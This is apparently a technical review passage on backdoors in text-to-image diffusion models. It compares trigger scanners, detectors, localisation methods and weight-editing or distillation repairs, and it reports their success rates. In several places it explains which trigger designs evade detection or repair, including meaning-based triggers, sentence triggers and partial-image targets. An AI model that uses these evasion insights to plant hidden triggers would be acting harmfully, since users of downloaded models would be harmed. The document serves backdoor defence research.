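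$$S(w) = \mathrm{median}\,\Big(\|\Delta W_K\,h(w)\|_2\;\|\Delta W_V\,h(w)\|_2\Big),$$

taking the median over the cross-attention layers and over four short templates such as "a photo of" followed by the token. If the adapter changes the text encoder, the program instead measures how far each token's vector has moved.

In tests on 840 backdoored adapters, the top-ranked token belonged to the trigger 89.4% of the time, and at least one of the top five did 99.4% of the time. A defender can put the top five tokens into prompts and check the images. But Liu and Zhang count finding any one token of a multi-token trigger as a success, so the defender may still have to work out the rest of the phrase.

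A benign adapter also has a highest-ranked token, often the word that activates its advertised style or character. TokenScanner decides whether an adapter contains a backdoor by comparing the adapter's scores with those of 200 benign adapters. It detected 96.6% of the backdoored adapters but also flagged 11.0% of the benign ones, so a defender should confirm any backdoor it reports by generating images.

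The calculation needs $\Delta W$, which an adapter file supplies directly. For a complete checkpoint, the defender must subtract the weights of the original clean model. Liu and Zhang did this to score the tokens of given prompts, but they tested the full vocabulary scan only on adapters. The scan is therefore not yet an established alternative for someone who has downloaded a complete model, and it wouldn't work without a trustworthy copy of the original.

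The scan also showed that a backdoor can respond to words the attacker didn't choose. Tokens close to the trigger in meaning or spelling often ranked highly too, as "fashionable" might if the trigger is "fashion". Most of these tokens activated the backdoor when Liu and Zhang tried them, so a defender who finds the exact trigger may still miss other words that produce the target.

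## Editing the model so that the trigger loses its effect

Once a company that runs a suspect model has found the trigger words, it can delete them from every prompt, but the backdoor stays in the file and anyone else who runs the file can still activate it. Concept editing repairs the file by changing a few weight matrices so that the model represents a chosen word differently. Researchers developed the technique for tasks such as updating facts and removing artists' styles. In the T2IShield paper, Wang and colleagues apply it to backdoors by treating each trigger as a concept to erase.

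### Editing as a least-squares problem

To disable a trigger, a defender needs a new version $W$ of each cross-attention matrix, $W_K$ and $W_V$, that gives a harmless output $v^*$ for the trigger's text vector $c$ and the old outputs for other words. Gandikota, Orgad and colleagues (2023), in *Unified Concept Editing in Diffusion Models*, express this as

$$\min_W \sum_{c_i \in E} \|W c_i - v_i^*\|^2 + \sum_{c_j \in P} \|W c_j - W_{\text{old}}\,c_j\|^2,$$

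where $E$ is the list of concepts to edit and $P$ the list of concepts to preserve. Their method is known as UCE. For a trigger, the usual choice is $v^* = W_{\text{old}}\,c_0$, where $c_0$ is the vector of an empty prompt.

Every term is a squared error, and $W$ enters each error linearly. Setting the derivative to zero therefore gives a linear equation with the solution

$$W = \Big(\sum_{E} v_i^* c_i^{\top} + \sum_{P} W_{\text{old}}\,c_j c_j^{\top}\Big)\Big(\sum_{E} c_i c_i^{\top} + \sum_{P} c_j c_j^{\top}\Big)^{-1}.$$

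The program computes this once for each matrix, without any training, and the whole edit takes less than a minute.

To see how the edit can go wrong, suppose a text vector has only two numbers and the matrix has a single row, (2, 3). An empty prompt gives the output 1, so the trigger should also give 1 after the edit.

| Word | Vector | Old output | Desired output | Output if only "boat" is preserved | Output if "boat" and "lake" are preserved |
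|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| boat | (1, 0) | 2.0 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 2.48 |
| lake | (0.6, 0.8) | 3.6 | 3.6 | 2.0 | 2.80 |
| trigger | (0, 1) | 3.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.64 |

With only "boat" on the preserve list, the new matrix is (2, 1). The trigger and "boat" both get the desired output, but "lake" changes too because its vector partly points in the trigger's direction. Adding "lake" to the list means the matrix's two numbers must meet three conditions, so the formula spreads the error among the conditions. The matrix becomes (2.48, 1.64), and no word gets exactly the desired output.

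Stable Diffusion v1.4 has text vectors of 768 numbers, which leaves much more room. A short list creates the opposite problem, because the second bracket has no inverse unless the listed vectors cover all 768 directions. *Empty SPACE* (2026) describes a version of the objective with a third term that guarantees an inverse and helps to preserve other concepts. TIME, an earlier editing method, uses the penalty $\lambda\|W - W_{\text{old}}\|^2$ for this purpose. With that penalty, one trigger $c$ and no preserve list, the solution simplifies to

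$$W = W_{\text{old}} + \frac{(v^* - W_{\text{old}}\,c)\,c^{\top}}{\lambda + \|c\|^2}.$$

The output for any other word $x$ then changes in proportion to $c^{\top}x$, the overlap between that word's vector and the trigger's. An edit is therefore safest when the trigger's vector overlaps little with those of ordinary words.

The number of triggers is unlikely to be a problem. Gandikota and colleagues erased 100 artists' styles at once, and the FID rose only from 14.49 to 15.09, though it reached 72.40 with 500 artists. According to *Concept Removal for Frontier Image Generative Models* (2026), the method works not only with Stable Diffusion but with any architecture whose cross-attention uses linear projections.

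### Editing the text encoder instead

*ReFACT* (Arad, Orgad and Belinkov, 2023) changes one matrix in the text encoder and leaves cross-attention unchanged. Each layer of the encoder contains a small network made of two matrices with a nonlinear function between them. Arad and colleagues treat the second matrix, $W$, as a store of facts that maps an input vector, called a key, to an output vector, called a value. In their main example, the key represents "The President of the United States" and the value represents the person the model draws.

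An edit has three steps:

1. The program averages the key at the last token of the phrase over several prompts, which gives $k^*$.
2. It searches for a value $v^*$ that makes the encoder represent the phrase much as it represents the desired replacement. The search also moves the phrase away from its old meaning and from unrelated captions.
3. It changes the matrix so that $k^*$ returns $v^*$:

$$\hat W = W + \frac{(v^* - W k^*)\,(C^{-1}k^*)^{\top}}{(C^{-1}k^*)^{\top}k^*}$$

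Here $C = KK^{\top}$, where the columns of $K$ are keys collected from Wikipedia text. Multiplying $\hat W$ by $k^*$ gives exactly $v^*$. Among all the matrices that do this, $\hat W$ has the smallest total squared change in its outputs for the Wikipedia keys. ReFACT therefore also solves a least-squares problem, which is why *A Comprehensive Survey on Concept Erasure in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (2025) groups it with UCE. Unlike ReFACT, UCE allows a small error on the trigger in exchange for smaller errors elsewhere. To disable a trigger, the defender uses an empty prompt as the replacement.

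ReFACT changes 0.24% of the model's parameters, while TIME, which edits the cross-attention layers, changes 1.95%. In a test on 100 edits to people and objects, ReFACT succeeded 93% of the time on the edited phrase and 87% on related prompts, and left 95% of unrelated prompts unaffected.

The edits also affect similar words. Editing "cat", for example, also changed the pictures for "kitten". This could help against backdoors that respond to words close to the trigger, but if the trigger is an ordinary word, it could also damage the pictures for similar words.

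### Sixteen triggers whose location was known

The T2IShield paper tests ReFACT and UCE on eight Rickrolling and eight VillanDiffusion triggers, with 100 triggered prompts for each. ReFACT cut the average attack success rate from 0.97 to 0.01, and UCE cut it to 0.20.

Wang and colleagues also tested whether the edited models draw what the user asked for, by measuring the CLIP similarity between images generated from triggered prompts and benign images generated without the trigger. The average similarity was 0.52 before editing, 0.85 after ReFACT and 0.53 after UCE. The table shows the averages for each attack, calculated from the paper's figures for each trigger.

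| Triggers | ASR after UCE | ASR after ReFACT | Similarity after UCE | Similarity after ReFACT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rickrolling, 8 unusual letters | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.53 | 0.90 |
| VillanDiffusion, 8 words and tags | 0.41 | 0.01 | 0.53 | 0.80 |
| All 16 | 0.20 | 0.01 | 0.53 | 0.85 |

UCE's effect varied widely between triggers, which its average ASR doesn't show. It had no effect on "coffee", "kitty" and "mignneko", which still worked every time, while the other thirteen triggers worked at most 21% of the time. On the Rickrolling models, the repair would look perfect if judged by ASR alone, because UCE stopped the attacker's picture from appearing, but the images that replaced it were about as far from the benign ones as the attacker's had been.

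Wang and colleagues' explanation is that editing methods are designed for words with a meaning, such as objects and artists' names, while triggers are usually meaningless tokens. They believe such tokens are easier to represent in the text encoder, which ReFACT edits, than in cross-attention, which UCE edits.

This can't be the whole explanation, because UCE failed on both "coffee" and "kitty", which are ordinary words. For Rickrolling, the location of the backdoor probably matters more. The tampered encoder replaces the user's description of boats and a lake with the target before the text reaches cross-attention, so UCE can break the link to the target but can't recover the original description. ReFACT can prevent the replacement because it changes the encoder itself. VillanDiffusion's text version leaves the encoder unmodified, so UCE's failures there need another explanation.

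In the tests, the defender already knows the trigger. T2IShield's own search sometimes misses the trigger, which then remains fully active. If the search returns the wrong word, the edit erases a harmless one. But an edit is permanent, so a company only has to locate a trigger correctly in one prompt to disable it in all later ones. On an RTX 3080, ReFACT took 63 seconds and UCE took 5, which is fast enough for an occasional repair.

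The similarity score also would not show whether an edit to "latte" had left the model unable to draw a latte, because the benign images come from prompts without the trigger.

### A retest with longer triggers

*Backdoor Sentinel*, by a different group (Wang and colleagues), tests ReFACT and UCE on four other backdoors in Stable Diffusion v1.4. Two are BadT2I backdoors that add a patch to the image. The trigger is an invisible character, the zero-width space, in one and the sentence "I like this photo." in the other. The third, planted with EvilEdit, makes the model draw a zebra for "beautiful dog". The fourth, planted by personalisation, turns a dog into a toy when the prompt contains the tag "\<dog-toy\>".

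| Backdoor | ASR before | ASR after ReFACT | ASR after UCE | Clean FID before | Clean FID after ReFACT | Clean FID after UCE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadT2I, one token | 1.000 | 0.005 | 0.008 | 39.27 | 39.39 | 128.50 |
| BadT2I, sentence | 1.000 | 0.745 | 0.001 | 41.19 | 41.18 | 46.67 |
| EvilEdit | 0.468 | 0.373 | 0.006 | 36.28 | 36.76 | 112.40 |
| Personalisation | 0.929 | 0.817 | 0.914 | 54.80 | 54.75 | 73.27 |

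Clean FID here compares the model's images for clean prompts with those of an untampered reference model, so the values aren't comparable with FIDs computed against photographs.

ReFACT hardly changed clean images in any test, but it disabled only the one-token trigger. UCE disabled three of the four triggers but badly damaged clean images in two of those cases. It combined a low ASR with a modest loss of quality only on the sentence trigger, which ReFACT had failed to remove. Neither method repaired the personalisation backdoor.

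Wang and colleagues attribute ReFACT's failures to triggers with several tokens, and the design of the edit suggests a possible reason. ReFACT changes the encoder's output at the last token of the phrase. The encoder processes text from left to right, so the vectors of the earlier tokens don't change, and the denoising network still receives "I like this". If the network has learned to respond to the whole sentence, those words may be enough to produce the patch.

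But the number of tokens doesn't fully explain the results. ReFACT completely disabled the two-token trigger "mignneko" in the T2IShield tests. As Gandikota and colleagues describe it, UCE also aligns only the last token of a phrase, yet it removed the sentence trigger almost entirely.

Wang and colleagues agree with the T2IShield paper that UCE does damage on the one-token trigger because it can't precisely erase a token without a clear meaning. The overlap term in the formula may explain why. An invisible character contributes almost nothing of its own, so its vector may consist largely of what all text vectors have in common. Redirecting it would then disturb every word in every prompt.

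On EvilEdit, UCE also damaged the model's output for prompts without the trigger. Clean FID tripled, even though the clean prompts in the paper's evaluation set for this attack don't mention dogs. The paper's text describes a large rise in FID for triggered prompts, but its table shows a fall from 134 to 116 for those prompts and the large rise in clean FID.

The EvilEdit backdoor worked less than half the time even before the defense was applied, so its results are weaker evidence than the others. Wang and colleagues also have a competing method, TNC-Detox, which doesn't need to locate the trigger and left an ASR of at most 0.04 in the same tests. Still, their finding that ReFACT works well on a single meaningless token agrees with the earlier results. Their new finding is that this success doesn't extend to sentences or phrases.

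### Why erasing "beautiful dog" does not bring back the dog

An empty prompt is a sensible replacement for a trigger that has no meaning, such as an invisible character, because the rest of the prompt still describes the whole picture after the defender disables the trigger.

An object-replacement backdoor is different because its trigger is a phrase that users need for ordinary prompts. Suppose the trigger "beautiful dog" makes the model draw a zebra. If the defender maps that phrase to the outputs for an empty prompt, the model stops drawing the zebra, but the edit does not restore the dog. A user who types "a beautiful dog on a beach" may get an empty beach or a beach with some arbitrary object on it.

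The ASR doesn't measure this. For EvilEdit, Wang and colleagues use a classifier that checks whether the image shows the attacker's target, so an empty beach counts as a success for the defender. After UCE, the ASR was 0.006 and almost all the zebras were gone. But the FID for triggered prompts had fallen only from 134 to 116, so the images were still far from what a clean model would draw.

The edit can also harm prompts that the attacker did not target. The vector for "dog" in "beautiful dog" overlaps with the vector for "dog" in other prompts, so editing one affects the other. Wang and colleagues warn that carelessly removing the false association may make the model lose the concept of a dog entirely.

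A better replacement might solve much of this. The formula accepts any output as $v^*$, so the defender could direct "beautiful dog" to the outputs for "lovely dog", provided "lovely dog" still produces a dog. Gandikota and colleagues similarly redirect an artist's name to "art" instead of to an empty prompt. In the retest, UCE directed the trigger to an empty string, so the results don't show how well a meaningful replacement would work. The defender would also have to work out what the trigger meant before the attack. That is easy for "beautiful dog" but harder for a tag such as "\<dog-toy\>", which the publisher may have added legitimately as the name of a concept.

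### Unlearning a known trigger

In 2025, five researchers at the University of Southern California introduced two methods that use the backdoored model's own clean behaviour to correct its response to the trigger. For both methods, the defender must be able to read the weights and know the trigger, but doesn't need the original training data or a clean copy of the model. The researchers tested both methods on two versions of Stable Diffusion v1.4 with BadT2I backdoors. In one, the trigger adds a patch in the top left corner of the image, and in the other it turns the whole image black and white.

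Jha, Vaithinathan Aravindan and colleagues (2025), in *Backdoor Defense in Diffusion Models via Spatial Attention Unlearning*, look for the part of the image that the trigger affects. The program generates images with and without the trigger, averages the latents of each group and subtracts one average from the other. The difference shows where the trigger acts and how strongly. For a new image, the program compares the latent with this pattern and builds two masks. The primary mask $m_p$ covers the regions that match closely, and the secondary mask $m_s$ covers a blurred, wider area around them. The program then blends the triggered latent $h_p$ with the clean latent $h_c$:

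$$h = h_p\,(1 - m_p)(1 - m_s) + \alpha\,h_c\,m_p + \tfrac{\alpha}{2}\,h_c\,m_s$$

Outside both masks, the triggered latent stays as it is. Inside them, the clean latent replaces it, and a final blur hides the seams.

The printed formula doesn't quite match the description. The paper describes a gentle mixture of both latents in regions covered only by the secondary mask. There, $m_p = 0$ and $m_s = 1$, so the formula removes the triggered latent and adds only $\alpha/2$ of the clean one. A reimplementation should use weights that add up to 1.

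Jha and colleagues report that the method removed the patch from every image in a set of more than 100. The CLIP-IQA score, which measures how good an image looks but not whether it matches the prompt, rose from 0.6496 to 0.7023. For the black-and-white backdoor, they report partial success without giving a figure. A mask can isolate a patch in a corner, but not an effect that covers the whole image.

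The method's practical value is doubtful even for patches. To obtain the clean latent, the defender has to run the prompt without the trigger, which already produces a clean image. Despite the word "unlearning" in its name, the method edits the latents of each image and doesn't change the model's weights, so the backdoor remains for anyone who runs the model without the extra steps.

The group's later method does change the weights. Vaithinathan Aravindan, Jha and colleagues (2025), in *Sealing The Backdoor*, call it Self-Knowledge Distillation with Cross-Attention Guidance, or SKD-CAG. The backdoored model plays two roles. As the teacher, it receives a clean prompt such as "a majestic castle on a hill". As the student, it receives the same prompt with the trigger added. Training then adjusts the student's denoising network to reduce

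$$L = (1-\alpha)\,\mathrm{mean}\big[(P_T - P_S)^2\big] + \alpha\,\mathrm{mean}\big[(M_T - M_S)^2\big],$$

where $P_T$ and $P_S$ are the teacher's and student's noise estimates and $M_T$ and $M_S$ are their cross-attention maps. Elijah's retraining for noise triggers rests on the same idea.

The clean prompt doesn't contain the trigger words, so the teacher's run has no attention maps for them. Vaithinathan Aravindan and colleagues tried three substitutes: random noise, which scatters the trigger's attention over the image; a black image, which reduces its attention to almost nothing; and the maps of random words inserted in the trigger's place. People then judged whether images from 100 triggered prompts still showed the patch or the black-and-white style.

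| Method | Patch removed | Style removed |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning on the original clean images | 97% | 81% |
| Concept erasure, an older training method | 20% | 59% |
| Matching noise estimates only | 97% | 90% |
| SKD-CAG, random noise | 100% | 85% |
| SKD-CAG, black image | 98% | 93% |
| SKD-CAG, random words | 45% | 76% |

Most of the repair comes from matching the noise estimates. Adding the best version of attention guidance repaired three more images in 100 on each backdoor, too few to rule out chance. Vaithinathan Aravindan and colleagues see the main benefit of guidance as making the repaired images look more like those the model generated before the attack. When the model was trained on attention alone ($\alpha = 1$), it still produced the patch every time, presumably because attention maps show where a word affects the image but not what it adds to the image. The best setting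 for $\alpha$ was 0.5.

Even the perfect score leaves some uncertainty, because a backdoor that still worked 3% of the time would have about a 5% chance of producing no patch in 100 images.

The defender may not need the complete trigger. In the patch model, the trigger was "New Trigger". Training with only "New" removed the patch from 99% of images, and training with only "Trigger" removed it from 95%. SKD-CAG would therefore work well with searches that find one word of a phrase, such as TokenScanner. However, the evidence comes from one two-word trigger, and a long sentence might behave differently. The paper also doesn't compare SKD-CAG with ReFACT or UCE, so it is unclear whether SKD-CAG would do better on the sentence trigger that ReFACT failed to remove.

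SKD-CAG has the same difficulty with object replacement as an edit towards an empty prompt. Its teacher prompt is the triggered prompt with the trigger removed, which works only if the trigger contributes nothing to the picture. Removing "beautiful dog" from "a beautiful dog on a beach" leaves a prompt about a beach, so the student would learn to leave out the dog. Using "a dog on a beach" as the teacher prompt should avoid this, but the published tests cover only the patch and the black-and-white style.

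## Why varied and covert triggers are hard to find

Both routes to repair depend on finding the trigger. In *Backdoor Sentinel*, Wang and colleagues argue that triggers are too diverse and covert for a defender to recover or localise them accurately. The argument favours their own repair method, which doesn't need the trigger. Their experiments measure how well methods detect triggered prompts and repair models, but not how well they find the trigger words. Most of the evidence for or against the claim therefore has to come from other papers.

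Finding a trigger involves problems of very different difficulty. A defender has to notice that a prompt contains a trigger and then work out which tokens carry it. In some backdoors no single token carries the trigger, so even a perfect ranking of individual words wouldn't reveal it.

### How many triggers are possible

CLIP's vocabulary has about 49,000 tokens. Generating one image took 14 seconds on the consumer graphics card in the T2IShield tests. At that speed, a defender without a triggered prompt could try every token once in about eight days. Trying all two-token sequences would take about a thousand years. Trying all three-token sequences, of which there are about $10^{14}$, would take about 50 million years, or 50,000 years on hardware a thousand times faster.

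Most of these sequences are nonsense, so searching only plausible phrases would be much quicker, but it would miss some strings that attackers use, such as an invisible character or "mignneko". Zhai and colleagues write that defending text-to-image generators by examining the model alone remains hard because the search space is vast and the generators consist of several modules. TokenScanner scans the vocabulary much faster, but it has been shown to work only on adapters.

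The search is far smaller if a prompt is known to contain the trigger. A 20-token prompt contains only 210 unbroken sequences, and a program could generate an image from each in 49 minutes. The hard part is then picking out the triggered prompt from the clean ones.

### Noticing that a prompt is triggered

T2IShield's two tests and UFID rely on the target dominating the image. Zhai and colleagues tested two versions of the Rickrolling attack, one that replaced the whole picture and one that changed only an attribute such as the style. The AUROC of T2IShield's Frobenius-norm test fell from 0.95 on the first to 0.50 on the second, which is no better than guessing. The covariance test fell from 0.94 to 0.80.

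The form of the trigger mattered much less. The target in VillanDiffusion fills the whole picture, and the Frobenius-norm test had an AUROC of 0.85 for both the one-token trigger "kitty" and the two-token trigger "mignneko". These detectors therefore struggle mainly with varied targets. In discussing their detection results, Wang and colleagues also attribute the difficulty to targets that take up only part of the image, whereas *Backdoor Sentinel* attributes it to varied triggers.

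NaviT2I doesn't need a dominant target, but the trigger's effect has to be visible at the first denoising step. BadT2I's one-token trigger has a visible effect, and both groups measured NaviT2I's accuracy on it at 91%. The effect seems to be much weaker for a personalisation backdoor, planted by Wang and colleagues, that turns a dog into a toy. This backdoor hardly disturbed the network's noise estimates in the early steps, and NaviT2I's accuracy on it was only 53%.

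Zhai and colleagues had measured 96% on another personalisation backdoor, which draws a Chow Chow when the prompt contains "* car". Turning a car into a dog changes the layout of the picture from the start, while a toy dog can have roughly the same outline as a real one. This difference may explain why NaviT2I detected one backdoor and missed the other.

The mathematical bound behind NaviT2I doesn't exclude such failures, because it permits a large effect at the first step but doesn't guarantee one.

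An attacker can't delay the effect until the end of the denoising process, at least with BadT2I. When Wang and colleagues trained BadT2I backdoors only on the last 40% of the process, the attack never worked, while training on the first 60% gave a 100% success rate. NDDL works best in the middle of the process, so it has a better chance than NaviT2I of catching a backdoor that takes effect after the first step, though it needs more computation.

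New attacks can also expose weaknesses that older tests missed. Li and colleagues, who developed NDDL, tested five detectors on five attacks with Stable Diffusion v1.5. All five detectors had their lowest accuracy on STEBA, an attack from 2026 whose trigger is "A Object:". UFID dropped to 53%, T2IShield to 73% and NaviT2I to 80%, while NDDL still reached 97%. A backdoor can therefore be hard to detect even if its trigger is a fixed, ordinary string of text.

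### Conflicting results for T2IShield

Published results differ sharply on how well T2IShield detects backdoors that change only part of the image. The table shows its accuracy on test sets with equal numbers of triggered and clean prompts, so guessing would score 50%. Where a cell has two figures, the first is for the Frobenius-norm test and the second for the covariance test.

| Study | Stable Diffusion | Source of prompts | BadT2I, one token | BadT2I, sentence | EvilEdit |
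|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues | v1.4 | MS-COCO | 52%, 51% | 50%, 51% | 51%, 49% |
| Zhai and colleagues | v1.4 | MS-COCO | 50%, 53% | 46%, 57% | 49%, 51% |
| Li and colleagues | v1.5 | DiffusionDB | 85% for both triggers together | – | 85% |

*Semantic-level Backdoor Attack against Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* reports that on BadT2I, the Frobenius-norm test flagged 13.6% of triggered prompts and the covariance test flagged 7.4%. On a clean model, where every alarm is false, they flagged 11.4% and 5.4%. On EvilEdit, they flagged 35.2% and 10.8% of triggered prompts, so only the Frobenius-norm test noticeably exceeded its false alarm rate.

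The model version can't explain the gap, because the fourth study also used Stable Diffusion v1.5. Triggers that failed to activate the backdoor don't fully explain it either. The EvilEdit backdoor in *Backdoor Sentinel* worked only 47% of the time, which would make it harder to detect, but T2IShield still performed at about the level of guessing when Zhai and colleagues kept only the EvilEdit prompts that activated the backdoor. In *Backdoor Sentinel*, the BadT2I backdoors worked every time, and T2IShield did no better on them.

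In Zhai and colleagues' experiments, T2IShield's Frobenius-norm test had an AUROC between 0.49 and 0.51 on BadT2I and EvilEdit, which is about chance, so a different threshold wouldn't have helped. T2IShield's covariance test, however, learns from triggered prompts. If Li and colleagues retrained it on prompts from each attack, it could have learned signs of BadT2I and EvilEdit that were absent from the original version's training data. They don't state which of the two tests they used.

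Retraining T2IShield can't be the whole explanation, however, because NaviT2I, which has no classifier to retrain, also did unusually well in the same study. Its accuracy on EvilEdit was 95%, compared with 72% in the original NaviT2I tests, which used the same trigger, "beautiful cat".

This points to a difference in the prompts or in the backdoored models. DiffusionDB contains prompts that people wrote for an image generator, while MS-COCO contains captions for photographs. Zhai and colleagues also mention that EvilEdit is less effective on MS-COCO captions. For BadT2I, the target may differ too. Both groups that measured low accuracy used a small patch as the target. Li and colleagues don't specify theirs, and T2IShield would detect a larger change to the image more easily.

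The AUROC figures in the NDDL paper don't resolve the question. For every detector and attack on Stable Diffusion v1.5, AUROC and accuracy are within about one percentage point of each other. The gap is usually larger for detectors that give each prompt a graded score, as in the other two studies. Li and colleagues may have calculated AUROC from yes-or-no decisions, which would explain the near match. In that case, AUROC would depend on the threshold, as accuracy does.

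Settling the conflict would require running the same version of T2IShield on the same backdoored models with both sets of prompts. Li and colleagues' high figure for T2IShield is unlikely to reflect bias towards their own method, NDDL, since a low figure would have made NDDL look better. But three groups found T2IShield close to useless on BadT2I, and two of them found the same on EvilEdit. If T2IShield detects nothing, that is not good evidence that a model has no backdoor of this kind.

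### Working out which tokens carry the trigger

T2IShield's search assumes that half of a triggered prompt still activates the backdoor, but this assumption fails for triggers that need several tokens. NaviT2I and NDDL avoid this problem by changing one token at a time.

Li and colleagues compared all three methods on four forms of trigger. The table shows how often each method identified every trigger token on Stable Diffusion v1.5.

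| Form of trigger | Attack | T2IShield | NaviT2I | NDDL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One token (an invisible character) | BadT2I | 86.8% | 96.8% | 98.8% |
| Several tokens ("cool car") | MasqLoRA | 81.3% | 96.8% | 98.5% |
| Special character (Cyrillic "o") | Rickrolling | 89.2% | 93.3% | 96.0% |
| Sentence ("I like this photo.") | BadT2I | 73.8% | 81.5% | 89.2% |

The one-token and sentence triggers give the fairest comparison because both come from BadT2I, whereas the other two rows change the attack as well as the form of the trigger. T2IShield scored 13 percentage points lower on the sentence than on the single token, NaviT2I 15 points lower and NDDL 10 points lower. On Stable Diffusion XL, a larger model, all three again scored lowest on the sentence, at 71.8% for T2IShield, 80.7% for NaviT2I and 84.3% for NDDL.

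Part of this drop comes from the strict measure, which requires a method to get every token right. "I like this photo." has five tokens, counting the full stop. If NDDL found each one as reliably as it finds a one-token trigger, and its errors were independent, it would recover the whole sentence $0.988^5$, or 94%, of the time. The same calculation gives 85% for NaviT2I. Their actual results were about four to five points lower, so each token in a sentence is only slightly harder to identify than a one-token trigger.

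The backdoor itself may cause some of the remaining difficulty. In tests by Zhai and colleagues, a BadT2I backdoor with a sentence trigger also activated on 7% of clean prompts, while one with a one-token trigger never did. The network had apparently learned to respond to more than the exact sentence. If most of the sentence is enough to activate the backdoor, changing one word may have little effect, and the method would give that word a low score.

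Li and colleagues must have adapted the two older methods, and the figures for those methods may depend on how they did it. T2IShield's search, as published, returns a single token, so it couldn't recover a whole sentence. NaviT2I skips very common words, which would normally include "I" and "this".

A text trigger can be invisible to people without being hard for a program to find. The text encoder receives a distinct token for a zero-width space or a Cyrillic "o", and NDDL found both at least 96% of the time, as the table shows.

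A company can also compensate for NDDL's occasional mistakes by collecting several triggered prompts. Suppose NDDL is right on 89.2% of prompts with a sentence trigger, and the company accepts an answer when at least two of three prompts produce it. If the errors are independent, the accepted answer is right about 97% of the time. The gain would be smaller if NDDL kept missing the same word. The extra prompts are worth collecting because a wrong answer can lead the company to erase a harmless concept from the model.

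Localisation is harder on newer models. Stable Diffusion 3.5 uses a transformer, the type of network behind most language models, instead of a U-Net. On this model, NaviT2I recovered the Rickrolling trigger 75.5% of the time and NDDL 87.5%, compared with 93.3% and 96.0% on Stable Diffusion 1.5. The rates were similar on PixArt-α, another transformer-based generator, at 78.2% and 87.1%. T2IShield has no result for either model, and Zhai and colleagues state that it can't run on transformer-based models because it needs the U-Net's attention maps.

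These results may be optimistic for other attacks, because Rickrolling puts its backdoor in the text encoder. Wang and colleagues tested NaviT2I on Stable Diffusion 3 Medium with BadT2I, which puts the backdoor in the denoising network. NaviT2I's accuracy was 51% for both the one-token and the sentence trigger, which is too low to select the prompts in which to look for a trigger.

### Triggers without a fixed word or pattern

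All three localisation methods return a list of tokens, which is useful only if the attacker tied the backdoor to particular tokens. *Semantic-level Backdoor Attack against Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* reports that existing detectors flagged only 2% to 25.8% of prompts whose trigger was a meaning rather than particular words. When the trigger was a sentence structure, the paper reports detection rates from 0.2% for T2IShield's covariance test to 83% for NaviT2I.

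Detection rates for triggers based on meaning overstate how well the detectors work, because the detectors also flag prompts on a clean model. NaviT2I flagged 12% of the triggered prompts but also 10% of the clean ones, and UFID flagged 20% and 19%. The covariance test flagged fewer triggered prompts than clean ones. Only the Frobenius-norm test, which flagged 26% against 11%, gave a defender useful information. The attack's designers reported all these figures, so they need independent confirmation.

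Even a defender who caught one of these prompts would have trouble using it. Replacing a single word often leaves the meaning of a sentence largely intact, so the trigger word may not stand out. Disabling the exact phrase might leave other wordings active. The defender would have to work out what the triggered prompts have in common, which none of the methods above does.

Zhai and colleagues suggested that backdoors without a fixed wording might be hard to plant in image generators. Their attempt, which used a writing style as the trigger, worked only 28.5% of the time and also activated on 16.3% of benign prompts. The attack on meaning, published later, succeeded every time in its authors' tests, so the difficulty of planting these backdoors is no longer a good reason to ignore them.

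Noise triggers can also lack the fixed pattern that the reconstruction methods look for. *Invisible Backdoor Attacks on Diffusion Models* (Li, Ma and Cheng, 2024) describes noise triggers that are nearly invisible and can vary between samples.

Invisibility alone shouldn't prevent reconstruction, because the search measures the response in the network or its images. A faint trigger is a problem only if the response is also faint. Variation is a more serious problem, although the search might still recover something that activates the backdoor if the patterns share an average.

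The claim in *Backdoor Sentinel* is therefore strongest for triggers of this kind, and for backdoors that the available detector misses. It is too strong for fixed words and phrases in a prompt that a defender already suspects, where the best method recovers the complete trigger 84% to 99% of the time on models with a U-Net. Someone who downloads a model doesn't know which kind of trigger it contains, if any. If a search finds nothing, the model could be clean, or its trigger could violate the search's assumptions.

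## Repairing a model without finding the trigger

A company can know that a prompt makes its model misbehave without knowing which words are responsible. Continuing to train the model on clean data is the easiest response, but *Awakening the Hydra* (2026) reports that this weakens a backdoor only gradually, and that training a LoRA adapter weakens it less than training all the weights. *Backdoor Sentinel*, by Wang and colleagues, uses the prompt that causes the misbehavior. Its method, TNC-Defense, generates images from the same prompts with the suspect model and a second model, then trains the suspect model to match the second model's images.

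### Looking for a jump between denoising steps

TNC stands for temporal noise consistency. With a clean prompt, the network's noise estimate changes little from one denoising step to the next. Wang and colleagues found that a trigger makes the estimate jump at certain steps, which they attribute to the run leaving its normal path and turning towards the target. They measure the jump as a mean squared error:

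$$\mathrm{TNC}_t(c) = \mathrm{MSE}\big(\hat\epsilon_t(c),\ \hat\epsilon_{t-1}(c)\big)$$

The detector, TNC-Detect, runs 500 clean prompts and records the mean $\mu_t$ and standard deviation $\sigma_t$ of this value at each step. It flags a new prompt if the value exceeds $\mu_t + k_t\sigma_t$ at any step it checks.

A fixed $k$ causes trouble because every extra step is another chance of a false alarm. If the clean values were normally distributed and independent, a limit of three standard deviations would flag about 4% of clean prompts over 30 steps and a third of them over 300. A limit of six would miss triggers early in the run, where the estimates vary most. TNC-Detect therefore adjusts $k$ to the spread at each step:

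$$k_t = 2.5 + 3.5\,\frac{\sigma_{\max} - \sigma_t}{\sigma_{\max} - \sigma_{\min}}$$

If $\sigma_t$ falls from 0.05 to 0.01 over the checked steps, $k_t$ rises from 2.5 to 6. At a step where $\sigma_t$ is 0.03 and the mean is 0.20, $k_t$ is 4.25 and the limit is 0.33.

The program checks only the first 60% of the run, the part that BadT2I backdoors need in order to work.

TNC-Detect needs the noise estimates but not the weights, so a company could give an outside auditor its logs and keep the model private. NDDL, the detector from Li and colleagues, also follows the run from step to step but needs access to the model's internals. The table shows accuracy on equal numbers of clean and triggered prompts.

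| Backdoor | NaviT2I, Stable Diffusion v1.4 | TNC-Detect, Stable Diffusion v1.4 | TNC-Detect, SDXL |
|---|---|---|---|
| BadT2I, one token | 91.4% | 93.8% | 92.2% |
| BadT2I, sentence | 74.5% | 91.2% | 87.5% |
| VillanDiffusion | 93.9% | 96.2% | – |
| EvilEdit | 63.4% | 74.4% | 66.4% |
| Personalisation | 52.7% | 74.9% | 67.7% |

The EvilEdit result on v1.4 may be better than it looks. That backdoor worked on only 47% of triggered prompts, and a detector that caught exactly the prompts where it worked would score 73%. The same reasoning doesn't apply to the personalisation backdoor, which worked 93% of the time.

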